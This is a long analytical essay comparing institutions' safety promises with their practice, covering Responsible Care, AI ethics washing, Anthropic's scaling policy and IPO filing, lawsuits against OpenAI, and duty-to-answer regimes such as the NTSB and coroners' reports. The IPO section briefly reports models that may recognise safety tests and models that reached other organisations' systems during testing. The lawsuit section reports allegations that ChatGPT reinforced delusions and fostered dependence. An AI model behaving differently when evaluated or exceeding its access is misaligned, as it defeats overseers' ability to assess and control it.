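In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen defend some of the gap between what companies say about corporate social responsibility (CSR) and what they do. A company that announces an ideal it does not yet meet gives its employees and critics something to quote. Its managers may also feel obliged to live up to what they have said. If companies could speak only of what they had already achieved, they would probably promise less and improve more slowly.

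There is some evidence that banks have become bound by standards they adopted partly for appearance. Patrick Haack, Dennis Schoeneborn and Christopher Wickert (2012) describe this "creeping commitment" among banks that adopted the Equator Principles, voluntary standards for lending to large projects such as dams.

Decoupling and aspirational talk look the same at first because both begin with a gap between what an institution says and what it does. If the talk is working, the gap should shrink, and practice should improve faster than at similar organisations that promised nothing. The comparison matters because practice might have improved anyway. It also helps to see whether quoting the promise has any effect inside the institution. Ahmed's diversity officer cited the council's decision on training, but it made no difference.

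An institution's response is most revealing when it can no longer ignore the gap between what it says and what it does. Suppose an operator has promised that its pumps will run in any credible flood, and then its own engineers find that they won't. The operator can raise the pumps to keep its promise, or it can rewrite the promise to cover only "most floods" so that it matches what the pumps already do.

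### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984, a leak of toxic gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies worldwide lost public trust. Canadian producers started a programme called Responsible Care the following year, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American industry body, adopted it in 1988 as a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes of practice on subjects such as preventing pollution, handling dangerous processes and informing neighbours. They assessed their own progress, and for many years the programme did not require outside certification or set explicit penalties for members that fell short.

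Many chemical companies never joined Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program, so Andrew King and Michael Lenox could compare members with non-members in *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (2000), using the toxic releases that American plants have to report to the government. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly.

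Comparing members with non-members is difficult because the two groups differed from the beginning. A dirty company may have easy improvements left to make, or it may be dirty because its processes are hard to clean up. In two studies published in 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to deal with this by using instrumental variables, a method that relies on a factor that pushes companies to join but doesn't otherwise affect the outcome. If companies that received such a push later had fewer accidents, the programme is probably the reason.

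| Study | Sample | Outcome | Members compared with non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | Some 3,600 plants of about 1,500 firms, 1987–1996 | Toxic releases | No faster improvement, possibly slower |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, on pollution | 3,278 plants of 1,759 firms, 1988–2001 | Air pollution, weighted by toxicity | 15.9% more |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, on accidents | 2,963 plants of 1,867 firms, 1988–2005 | Accidents per year | 2.99 fewer per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3% |

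*Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. That increase offset nearly four years of the average decline across the whole sample, which was about 4% a year. Because of this general decline, a member could still truthfully announce that its pollution was falling.

*Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* had the opposite result. The figures imply that membership cut the rate from about 4.3 accidents a year per 100 plants to about 1.3. A company with 20 plants would go from one accident every 14 months to one roughly every four years.

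One explanation is that accidents and routine pollution hurt different people. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, kills its employees and makes the news, so managers had good reason to follow the code on dangerous processes. Routine emissions mostly harm neighbours, who may never learn the cause. Membership may also have protected polluters from pressure by making them look responsible. This explanation fits both results, but someone could have explained the opposite results equally well.

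The accident result also depends on the instrument, which was regulatory pressure over pollution. Companies under such pressure were more likely to join, and the researchers assumed that the pressure did not affect accidents in any other way. That may not be quite true, because a manager who expects a pollution inspection may have the pipes checked, making them less likely to burst. Some of the 69% could therefore be due to regulatory pressure rather than to joining.

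If both estimates are roughly right, Responsible Care was aspirational talk about accidents but decoupled talk about pollution. Critics and defenders would do better to judge each of a programme's promises separately than to call the whole programme empty or successful.

### Ethics washing and its critics

In AI, a decoupled self-description is usually called "ethics washing", which means using ethical language, principles or committees mainly to look responsible or avoid regulation, without changing conduct much. In *Economies of Virtue*, Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022) collect other critics' names for AI ethics, including a rubber stamp, a fig leaf and a seductive diversion. They also acknowledge that critics can profit from the subject. Their book began with a grant of A$9,000, and they had noticed that AI ethics was "eminently fundable".

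Elettra Bietti objects in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) that critics have begun to treat ethics itself as a corporate trick. Calling a principle ethics washing doesn't establish whether the principle is right. A company may be right to refuse to sell face-recognition software to the police even if it does so for good publicity, and another company may do something terrible out of sincere conviction. The label also implies a purpose, so applying it requires evidence of intent, as a claim of deliberate absorption does.

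#### Counting words at OpenAI

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examines how OpenAI wrote about ethics between December 2015 and July 2025. Of 424 articles collected from the company's website, only 16 (3.8%) contained some form of the word "ethics". OpenAI had labelled 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of these used the word in the text. It was more common in research publications, appearing in 31 of 180, often in passing. Uses of "safe" and "safety" on the website rose from 64 in 2022 to 687 in 2024.

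The yearly counts for "ethics" add up to 16, the same as the number of articles, although five of the articles used some form of the word more than once. The table may count articles rather than uses, or leave out forms such as "ethical". The articles must contain between 21 and 26 uses in total. "Safe" and "safety" appear 1,688 times over the whole period, so even with 26 uses of "ethics" and its variants, the ratio is about 65 to one.

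Wilfley and colleagues conclude that there was "significant ethics washing", but their counts don't support this well, because ethics washing needs ethical language and they found that OpenAI hardly used any. Even if "safety" now serves the same purpose, a company that writes about safety 687 times in a year may also be doing a great deal of safety work. The researchers compared OpenAI's texts only with each other and left the comparison with practice to future research.

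The counts do support the smaller claim that a company that describes its responsibilities as "safety" and "risk" can easily take up a complaint about dangerous advice, but has no obvious place for one about who gains and who loses from AI. Luhmann would lead us to expect this. Showing that it happens at OpenAI would require comparing what happened to the two kinds of complaint.

#### Oversight that loses its influence

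*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) examines companies' decisions as well as their public image. It defines ethics suppression as ethical oversight that formally exists but has little practical effect, because it lacks authority or time, or because other priorities come first. This is close to decoupling, with competition added as a cause. Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and found that their ethics structures were much more visible than powerful.

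His choice of companies made this result likely. His criteria included documented controversies, internal dissent or ethical disputes, so he could hardly have found a company where oversight was working quietly. He found less visible conflict at Microsoft, but took this as a sign that even mature oversight is at risk. If both conflict and its absence support the theory, it is hard to see what evidence would count against it.

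The evidence on competition is also weak. Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru took place in 2020, two years before ChatGPT set off the present race, and Frimpong had no comparison group of companies under less pressure. He acknowledges that he coded all the material himself, relied on public secondary sources and interviewed nobody. His questions are still useful, especially whether a reviewer could ever delay a product. An embedded evaluator could answer that by counting how many launches reviewers asked to postpone and how many the company did postpone.

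### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good case for studying how promises and practice adjust to each other, because the company keeps the old versions online. The first version, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, with stronger safeguards required at higher levels. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models advanced faster than it could put the safeguards in place.

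For a while, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed what the company did. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its ASL-3 protections for the first time, because its evaluators thought the model might help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Anthropic had by then dropped another promise, made in 2023, to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including the tests that would give early warning of ASL-4.

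An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. This partly rebutted the criticism, but the policy still lacked the detailed warning tests. The main list of changes on Anthropic's website did not mention that the company had dropped the promise. A marked-up copy linked from the same page discussed it, but few people would look there.

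#### Version 3

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up the original form of its commitment to pause. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, goals the company publishes and grades itself against, and regular risk reports. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic gave several reasons. It had hoped its policy would lead to similar commitments elsewhere and eventually to laws, but governments had moved slowly. The science of testing had left it unsure whether some models had crossed a threshold. It also thought one company alone could not meet some of the higher safeguards, such as protecting its models against theft by the most capable states. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense when competitors were racing ahead.

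This rebuttal also raises a problem for the original policy. Even before the events of 2024 and 2025, it was foreseeable that rivals might not stop when Anthropic did, since a promise to pause alone matters only if others continue. Anthropic could answer that it had expected the others to follow, and that rewriting the promise was more honest than leaving in place one it would break.

Tech Trenches' blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues that the company replaced a line that could have prevented a release with one that documents it. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, was more sympathetic in the same *Time* article. He thought the change showed that methods for assessing risk were falling behind the models, and worried that danger might now rise gradually without setting off an alarm.

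Painter's worry is about losing what the old policy did best, which was to force a decision on a particular day by tying a threshold to a pause. Reports published every few months can each describe a slightly higher risk, and every increase may look acceptable compared with the last. However, METR's reviews of these reports have led to corrections and public disagreements that the old policy did not require. Version 3 probably gives outsiders more information than the old policy did, while committing Anthropic to less.

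The charge in the title of the Tech Trenches post is too simple, because the costly delay of the Mythos models came after the revision. But pausing has become more expensive. In 2023, Anthropic was worth around $4 billion. By its share sale in November 2026, it had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Some $69.8 billion of this is due within 12 months, or about $1.3 billion a week.

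Both times its practice conflicted with a promise, Anthropic rewrote the promise, which fits decoupling better than aspirational talk. The ASL-3 protections fit aspirational talk better, because the company described them before it needed them and then put them in place. To see which pattern continues, readers could list every promise in the current version and check at each revision whether Anthropic met, missed or removed it. The company could also publish this list itself. Its Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, describes how Anthropic is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments, but readers need to know which commitments it is meeting and which it is still working towards.

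### "A wiser and more coordinated civilization"

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants its models to have and is used in training them. In it, Anthropic admits that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop advanced AI differently, with more caution, less commercial pressure and more attention to whether AI systems have moral status. The company describes its strategy as a bet that taking part in AI development and trying to shape it is better than staying out. It says it takes full responsibility for its actions regardless.

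The passage faithfully restates an objection critics have long made. The bet it gives as a reason answers people who think Anthropic should not build such models at all. But many critics would let Anthropic take part and want it to be more cautious, and the bet does not explain why the company doesn't move slightly more slowly. "Full responsibility" does not answer them either, because the passage doesn't say what Anthropic would owe, or to whom, if the bet failed.

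The constitution accompanies its concession about the moral status of AI with a specific commitment. Anthropic commits to preserving the weights (the stored numbers that make up a model) of every model it has deployed for as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases such as a legal requirement. Anyone with access could check this. The constitution makes no comparable commitment alongside its concession about caution and commercial pressure.

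The admission may still imply a commitment for Anthropic. It is about a civilisation, so a company can consistently believe that everyone should slow down while refusing to slow down alone, but it can't consistently refuse when everyone else is ready. Anthropic has in effect accepted that it should support an enforceable agreement under which all the leading developers proceed more carefully, even if the agreement costs it money. Amodei's call in September for the industry to pace itself is consistent with that commitment, but a weak draft bill is hard to reconcile with it, and critics of the bill could reasonably have quoted the constitution.

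On a less flattering reading, which follows Ahmed's work on universities, readers may take the admission as proof of unusual wisdom and worry less about a company that knows it is in a bad race. No experiment has tested whether this passage has that effect. It might, since people in the experiments with mock trials and invented scandals often trusted a speaker more for admitting a fault.

### Eight states and OpenAI's statements about safety

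An institution's description of itself can also become the subject of a lawsuit. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana sued OpenAI separately in their own state courts, alleging that the company misled consumers about how safe ChatGPT is. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that, according to the states, OpenAI promoted the chatbot as safe and appropriate for young people without adequately disclosing its risks. The states also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged emotional dependence. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

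State consumer protection laws generally prohibit statements likely to mislead an ordinary customer about something that matters. In many states, this applies even if the company did not intend to mislead anyone. Such a case is therefore easier to prove than deliberate absorption, and a company's sincere belief in its own safety may be no defence.

Courts often treat vague praise as advertising that no sensible person relies on. They may treat "safe" as such praise or as a factual promise. If one conversation in a million contained dangerous advice, almost every user could call the product safe, but a service with a billion conversations a day would give dangerous advice 1,000 times a day. A more specific statement is easier to judge. According to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*, the attorneys general allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT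 as safe for children under 13. A court can ask whether the company said that and whether it had evidence.

The Tribune's *Eight US states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT safety* reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded to the lawsuit by saying that "no system can be perfect" and pointing to parental controls, break reminders and age-based protections. These changes are real and meet part of what the states want, but they don't address what OpenAI told parents earlier. The states also did not allege that OpenAI had promised perfection. However, a press statement on the day of a lawsuit is hardly a full defence, and the company can still answer the allegation in court.

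The Arkansas complaint also uses OpenAI's candour against it. It alleges that the company knew its products needed meaningful safeguards, since its leaders had "publicly acknowledged the risks" and its employees had raised safety concerns. Lawyers who read this may advise executives to acknowledge less, which would hurt critics who rely on such admissions.

Another weakness of suing over statements is that a company can make them accurate without changing its product. If a court only forbade OpenAI to make misleading claims about safety, the company could obey by describing ChatGPT more modestly. This is probably why the states ask for more. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports that they want changes to OpenAI's safety practices, and that Arkansas also wants to restrict the testing of advanced AI and the development of self-improving models until there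 are further safeguards. The states also claim that OpenAI created a public nuisance by endangering residents' health. Because that claim concerns the harm itself, OpenAI could not resolve it by rewording its statements.

### Anthropic's warnings to investors

A company selling shares to the public in the United States has the opposite incentive, because it can be sued for saying too little about its risks. Anthropic's public filing of 26 October devoted 93 of its 335 pages (28%) to risk factors, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. The share was about 14% for SpaceX, which also sells AI models. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight.

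*Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that an earlier draft of the filing repeated the concern that models may recognise Anthropic's tests, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". The company also called its safety work resource-intensive and said the financial return on it was uncertain. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic says in the filing that it can't guarantee its safeguards will be adequate or that it will correctly identify which abilities to restrict.

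The length of a company's risk disclosures is weak evidence of how seriously it takes a danger. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list many risks. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger behind thezvi complains that the company plays the danger down. He found only brief mentions of existential risk and thought Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

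Both observations fit the purpose of the document. Anthropic has to tell investors what could reduce the value of their shares, so it warns that AI might develop faster than its safeguards and adds that this "could adversely affect our business". This clearly illustrates Luhmann's point about a company translating damage into costs. But the law requires this translation, and Anthropic explains the danger to humanity more fully elsewhere, so the warning doesn't show that its leaders think in these terms.

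Anthropic says in its securities filing that the effects of regular use on mental health and cognitive development "are not yet fully understood", and that the risks may be particularly acute for children, as The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports. The eight states allege that OpenAI failed to give a similar warning. But few parents will read a securities filing, so a warning there hardly helps families, though it protects the company from its shareholders.

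Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in such a filing without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Warnings help the company only if they are complete. In 2023, a federal appeals court let part of a case against Facebook proceed because the company had allegedly described the misuse of its data as only a possibility when it had already happened. Anthropic warned investors that its models could gain access to other organisations' systems, and it had announced in July that they had already done so during tests. A filing that includes such incidents is much safer for the company than one that mentions only the possibility.

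On 19 November, the day the shares began trading, Amodei made a much firmer promise to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems, taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe and would stay under human control, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He added that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure. By contrast, thezvi interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic would slow down only together with the rest of the industry. Eleven days after his promise, Amodei announced a delay to Anthropic's next training run, which is closer to what he promised than to the filing.

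Shareholders have little power to hold Amodei to his promise. The seven founders control 50.1% of the vote through a single special share, and a trust elects four of the seven directors, so public investors can't outvote either of them. An investor could sue if the promise turned out to be false, but would probably have to use the general rule against securities fraud, because Amodei made the promise outside the filing. That rule requires proof that he knew it was misleading or was reckless about whether it was. His word "confidence" also describes a state of mind, but in *Omnicare* (2015), a case about share offerings, the US Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead if the speaker omits important facts about its basis. A plaintiff would therefore want to know what Anthropic's staff had told Amodei about a model's safety before he decided to release it.

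## Rules that oblige an institution to answer

Few critics can sue an institution over what it says about safety. Some safety systems give them an easier remedy by requiring the institution to answer objections in writing. This makes objections harder to ignore, but an institution can still absorb them by sending a prompt, polite reply. The rule's effect depends largely on who reads the answer and what they can do if it is inadequate.

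### Grading the reply to an accident investigation

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can recommend safety changes but cannot order them. It has issued more than 15,800 recommendations since 1967, according to its *Safety Recommendations*, each sent to the organisations it thinks best able to act. When one goes to the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), federal law requires a written reply within 90 days. The Secretary must accept or refuse the recommendation, in whole or in part, with a timetable for whatever the department accepts and reasons for whatever it refuses. Manufacturers and airlines have no such legal duty, although the Board asks them to reply too.

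The Board then grades the reply and keeps the recommendation open until it is satisfied or gives up. Under the NTSB's definitions, "acceptable action" means that the recipient has finished the work, so a promise is not enough. "Acceptable alternate action" means that the recipient met the same objective in another way, as the plant on the estuary would if it built a flood wall instead of raising its pumps. The Board closes a recommendation as "unacceptable action" when the recipient disagrees and further letters seem pointless. It can also mark a recommendation "reconsidered" if the recipient persuades it that there were good reasons to refuse.

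Recommendation A-23-6 followed the crash of a de Havilland DHC-3 Otter seaplane near Mutiny Bay in Washington state on 4 September 2022, which killed the pilot and all nine passengers. Investigators found that a lock ring was missing from the mechanism that adjusts the tail. A nut had unscrewed in flight, the mechanism had come apart, and the pilot could no longer control whether the nose pointed up or down.

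The Board addressed the recommendation to the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, in 2023. The company changed its maintenance manual so that mechanics must fit a new lock ring whenever they repair the mechanism or take it apart, instead of judging whether the used one is still good enough. The Board decided that this was adequate and closed the recommendation on 15 April 2026.

On the same day, the Board closed a related recommendation, A-23-7, about unapproved moisture seals, which can make the mechanism harder to assemble correctly. De Havilland Canada had told all operators that the seals were not approved and asked them to contact the company if they found any. The Board grades what the recipient did, so the grade does not show how many of these seals are still installed on aircraft.

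#### What the acceptance figures count

In 2025 the Board issued 131 recommendations and recorded 76 closures, 67 (88%) as acceptable and 9 as unacceptable. The percentage is easy to misread. Closure usually takes several years, so most of these closures probably concern older recommendations. The Board also counts closures once per recipient, so a recommendation sent to ten airlines can count ten times. The calculation leaves out recipients that neither comply nor finally refuse.

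The open cases look worse. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found 187 open recommendations to the FAA, about a third of which the Board had marked as having an unacceptable response. Over some 25 years, nearly a quarter of the Board's recommendations to the FAA had ended as unacceptable or been replaced by a new one after a later crash. In a fact sheet quoted by the aviation journalist Dan Pimentel, the FAA estimates that the two agencies "agree on a course of action about 80 percent of the time". That is compatible with the journalists' count, but it measures agreement on a course of action, which is easier than completing one.

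Expensive changes test the system more than revising a manual does. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB made urgent recommendations in March, and according to its annual report the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. The Board issued 50 more in January 2026. Six months later, its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, insisted that all 50 were necessary (*Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, 2026). WTOP's *NTSB chair urges Congress to implement safety recommendations* (2026) reports that by then the FAA and the Army had agreed to close a helicopter route and to stop relying on pilots to keep their distance by sight. The Senate and the House had each passed a bill, but Congress left for its August recess without agreeing on one.

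The Board can also be wrong. According to an archived NTSB page, it does not formally study the costs and benefits of its recommendations, whereas the FAA generally has to weigh both before it makes a rule. Some refusals the Board calls "unacceptable" may therefore be sensible. But the refusal, the reasons and the Board's disagreement are all on record, so Congress or a journalist can decide who has the better argument.

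### Comments on proposed rules

When a US agency proposes a rule, it normally has to invite public comments and consider them. Courts also require it to answer the significant ones, roughly those that would call for a change in the rule if correct. The agency publishes its answers with the final rule.

Courts can enforce an agency's duty to answer objections, but critics have to make their objections specific. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended a federal air-pollution plan for 23 states because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to answer one objection, that the plan might no longer make sense if some of those states dropped out. Four justices dissented, partly because they doubted that anyone had raised the objection clearly enough.

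A duty to answer comments doesn't guarantee commenters equal influence. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared what commenters requested with what the final rules contained, using more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments. Agencies appeared to move their rules towards what business commenters wanted, but not towards what other groups wanted, and the effect grew with the share of comments from business.

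*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt, at least for AI, that businesses had more influence because they sent better evidence. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while comments of the same length from universities and civil society groups cited more than nine. Universities also cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did.

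Citations are an imperfect measure of evidence because a company can describe its own operations without citing anything. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited far more law and government material than individual companies did. Tran and colleagues also did not examine whether the agencies changed anything, and agencies do not have to answer comments on a request for information. Their study therefore weakens one explanation of the 2006 result but does not test the result itself.

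They also report Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of the places where agencies cited a comment, they made no accompanying change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record that will survive in court. This could be large-scale absorption, but it could also be a lot of proper rebuttal, because an agency that explains why a comment is wrong has no reason to change the rule. Telling them apart would require reading the agencies' reasons as well as counting the changes.

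### Coroners' reports in England and Wales

Coroners in England and Wales investigate violent, unnatural and unexplained deaths. If a coroner finds circumstances that could kill someone else, the coroner must send a "prevention of future deaths" report to whoever may have the power to act. Reporting was discretionary until the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 made it a duty, as the Chief Coroner's *Chapter 16* explains.

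The recipient of a Prevention of Future Deaths report has 56 days to reply. According to Clyde & Co's *Prevention of Future Death reports* (2026), the reply should give the action taken or planned, with dates, or explain why there will be none. This is very close to asking for either an accommodation with a deadline or a rebuttal. The Chief Coroner's guidance, *Prevention of future deaths report and response publication process* (2026), adds a presumption that reports and replies will be published, partly so that people can hold recipients to "any promises of change".

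But a recipient who ignores the duty to reply faces no penalty. The law firm TLT points out that the coroner also has no power to test a reply that claims the problem is already fixed, because the coroner's role ends with the inquest. If a hospital promised new alarms by June, nobody would be responsible for checking that it had installed them.

Since January 2025, the Chief Coroner has tried to shame recipients of coroners' reports into replying by naming those who have not. The first list named 37 organisations, 17 of them in healthcare, according to Ashfords' *Dodging the ‘badge of dishonour’* (2025). The lists now appear every six months. Publicity probably prompted some replies, but 16 of the reports from 2024 still had at least one answer outstanding, according to the Chief Coroner's annual report, which Clyde & Co cites. When the firm checked the judiciary's website, two answers appeared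 to be two years overdue.

Measured response rates vary with the method:

| Measure | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| PFD Tracker, 1 July 2025 | 25.2% of responses overdue | Does not assess the quality of replies |
| InquestIQ, health department | 60% response rate over 803 reports | May miss replies sent privately |
| InquestIQ, NHS England | 62% over 507 reports | Same |
| InquestIQ, prison service | 78% over 166 reports | Same |

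TLT quotes the first figure, and the others come from InquestIQ's *Recipient Scorecards*, an unofficial dashboard. Coroners issue several hundred reports a year, so an official list of 37 bodies suggests much less silence than these figures do. The official list includes only cases that coroners' offices have confirmed, while trackers may count a reply as missing if it exists but never reached the website. The true rate of silence is probably lower than the trackers suggest. None of these figures distinguishes a reply that announces a new alarm from one that offers condolences and a strategy.

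### Petitions to the nuclear regulator

Anyone may petition the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to act against a nuclear plant, for instance by suspending its licence. NRC staff first decide whether the petition qualifies. If they accept it, a senior official eventually publishes a decision with reasons, and the Commission may review that decision.

Ginsberg (2018), in *Commission Briefing 10 CFR 2.206 Process*, counted the outcomes of 412 petitions since 1975. The NRC granted 95 (23%) at least in part, denied 51 (12%) but acted on the problem anyway, and denied the remaining 266 (65%) without acting. Ginsberg was general counsel of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, and presented the 35% that led to action as evidence that the process works.

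The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's 10 CFR 2.206 Petition Review Process* (2017) is less encouraging. The NRC issued no orders in response to the 38 petitions filed in fiscal years 2013 to 2016. Ginsberg argues, fairly, that an order is the most extreme remedy and a poor measure of success. But she also argues that petitions often duplicate work the staff have already begun. If so, some of the 35% would have happened without a petition.

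Petitioners told the inspector general that the NRC staff who judge a petition may be the same people who made the decision it challenges. Both staff and petitioners noted that the process was not designed for appeals. Courts seldom help petitioners, because they generally let an agency decide whether to take enforcement action.

The staff also found the criteria for rejecting petitions unclear, and sometimes missed their own deadlines. One proposed decision came 56 days after its 120-day target. The NRC's *Quarterly Status Report of Public Petitions* (2026) lists two open petitions about the restart of the Palisades plant in Michigan. At the end of 2025 they were eight and six months old, and staff were still deciding whether to accept them for review. The NRC had refused immediate action in September. Even an answer that meets the deadlines can come too late to affect a decision. One petitioner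 had withdrawn 7 of his 13 submissions after some of the licensing actions went ahead.

### Five features of a duty to answer

| | NTSB recommendations | Comments on US rules | Coroners' reports | Nuclear petitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named addressee | Chosen by the Board | The agency proposing the rule | Chosen by the coroner | The NRC |
| Deadline | 90 days for the Secretary of Transportation | None, but answers come with the final rule | 56 days | Targets the NRC can extend |
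| Published reply | Yes | Yes | Normally | Yes, if the NRC accepts the petition |
| Judge of the reply | The Board | A court, if someone sues | Nobody | The NRC itself |
| Consequence of a bad reply | A public grade of "unacceptable" | The court may set the rule aside | None, though silence can lead to naming | Rarely any |

The difference between the Board's 88% and the petitioners' 35% doesn't show that an outside judge accounts for it. The Board makes its recommendations after months of expert investigation, whereas anybody can file a petition, including people who are mistaken. The Board may also avoid asking for things it knows it will not get.

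The features serve different purposes, though. A named addressee prevents two organisations from each leaving the problem to the other. The deadline and publication let others see when an institution has not replied, as they do in the coroners' system. Only a judge can notice that a punctual reply has answered an easier question than the one asked, as happened with the measurements at Ravenglass. Of the four systems, comments on rules have the strongest consequence and produce the most carefully defended answers.

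### Replies written for the file

An institution that must reply to everything will develop a standard way of replying. If a court may examine the reply, lawyers will write it to withstand review and may cut sentences that admit doubt. Love's account of agencies building a defensible record describes this drawback as well as a benefit.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Cherry-Picking in the Post-Fukushima Era* gives a petitioner's own account of a formulaic reply. He had asked the NRC to change its rules, and objected that its staff had not properly simulated an experiment on how zirconium, the metal that encases nuclear fuel, burns in steam. The Commission's secretary told the staff to "consider and respond", but this did not oblige them to run the calculation he had asked for. In March 2013 they repeated that their earlier simulations, which he thought incomplete, had overestimated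 the burning. An NRC official disclosed further simulation results only in November 2015, after more complaints. This is only the petitioner's account, and the staff may have believed that the earlier work was sufficient.

Replies also take time that engineers could spend on the hazard. Some NRC staff told the inspector general that they had spent more than 150 hours on one petition. At 150 hours each, the 38 petitions would have taken 5,700 hours over four years, or about three years of one person's work. A national regulator can spare that much time. It could do so less easily if campaigners, or AI systems writing for them, sent thousands of detailed objections a month, so a workable duty to reply needs a threshold like the one for significant comments.

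When the body judging a reply keeps the file open until the work is done, an institution gains much less from a formulaic reply. De Havilland Canada, for example, would have gained little from writing to the Board that it took lock rings seriously.

### What AI developers have to answer

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. None of these laws gives outside critics a right to an answer. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires developers to publish a way for the public to contact them, but does not require them to reply.

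#### Employees

The law comes closest to requiring an answer when the critic is an employee. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that California requires large developers to let covered employees report catastrophic risks anonymously. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and response, and give its officers and directors quarterly summaries. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois has the same two requirements and also lets employees use a hotline run by the state's attorney general, while New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

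These rules give employees someone to raise a concern with and set a regular deadline for replies, but the reply is private and the company judges whether it is adequate. "We are still looking into this" would be a valid update several months in a row. The protection is also narrow, since the Illinois bill covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who designs chips and notices a danger by chance would probably not qualify. In California, covered employees can sue over retaliation themselves, as Wilson Sonsini notes, but that doesn't get their original objection answered.

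Staff sometimes need a way to force their institution to reply publicly. Beyond Nuclear's *UCS's Lochbaum* recounts how seven NRC employees used the public petition process against their own agency in 2016. None of the AI laws gives a developer's staff an equivalent.

#### Auditors

Only Illinois requires independent audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and the duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. An earlier version of California's SB 53, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), included an audit requirement, but legislators removed it. New York dropped its requirement after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Critics could call this capture, though the influence alone does not prove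 it.

Under the Illinois bill, the developer chooses and pays the auditor but may not make the payment depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and its report must describe any material departure from the law's requirements and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain the redactions as far as secrecy allows.

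The audit section does not require the developer to answer the auditor's recommendations. A company could publish a report that recommends independent control over its test results, do nothing, and publish the same recommendation a year later, complying with the publication rule both times. The attorney general could act if the company had broken the law, but an auditor may also recommend useful measures that the law does not require.

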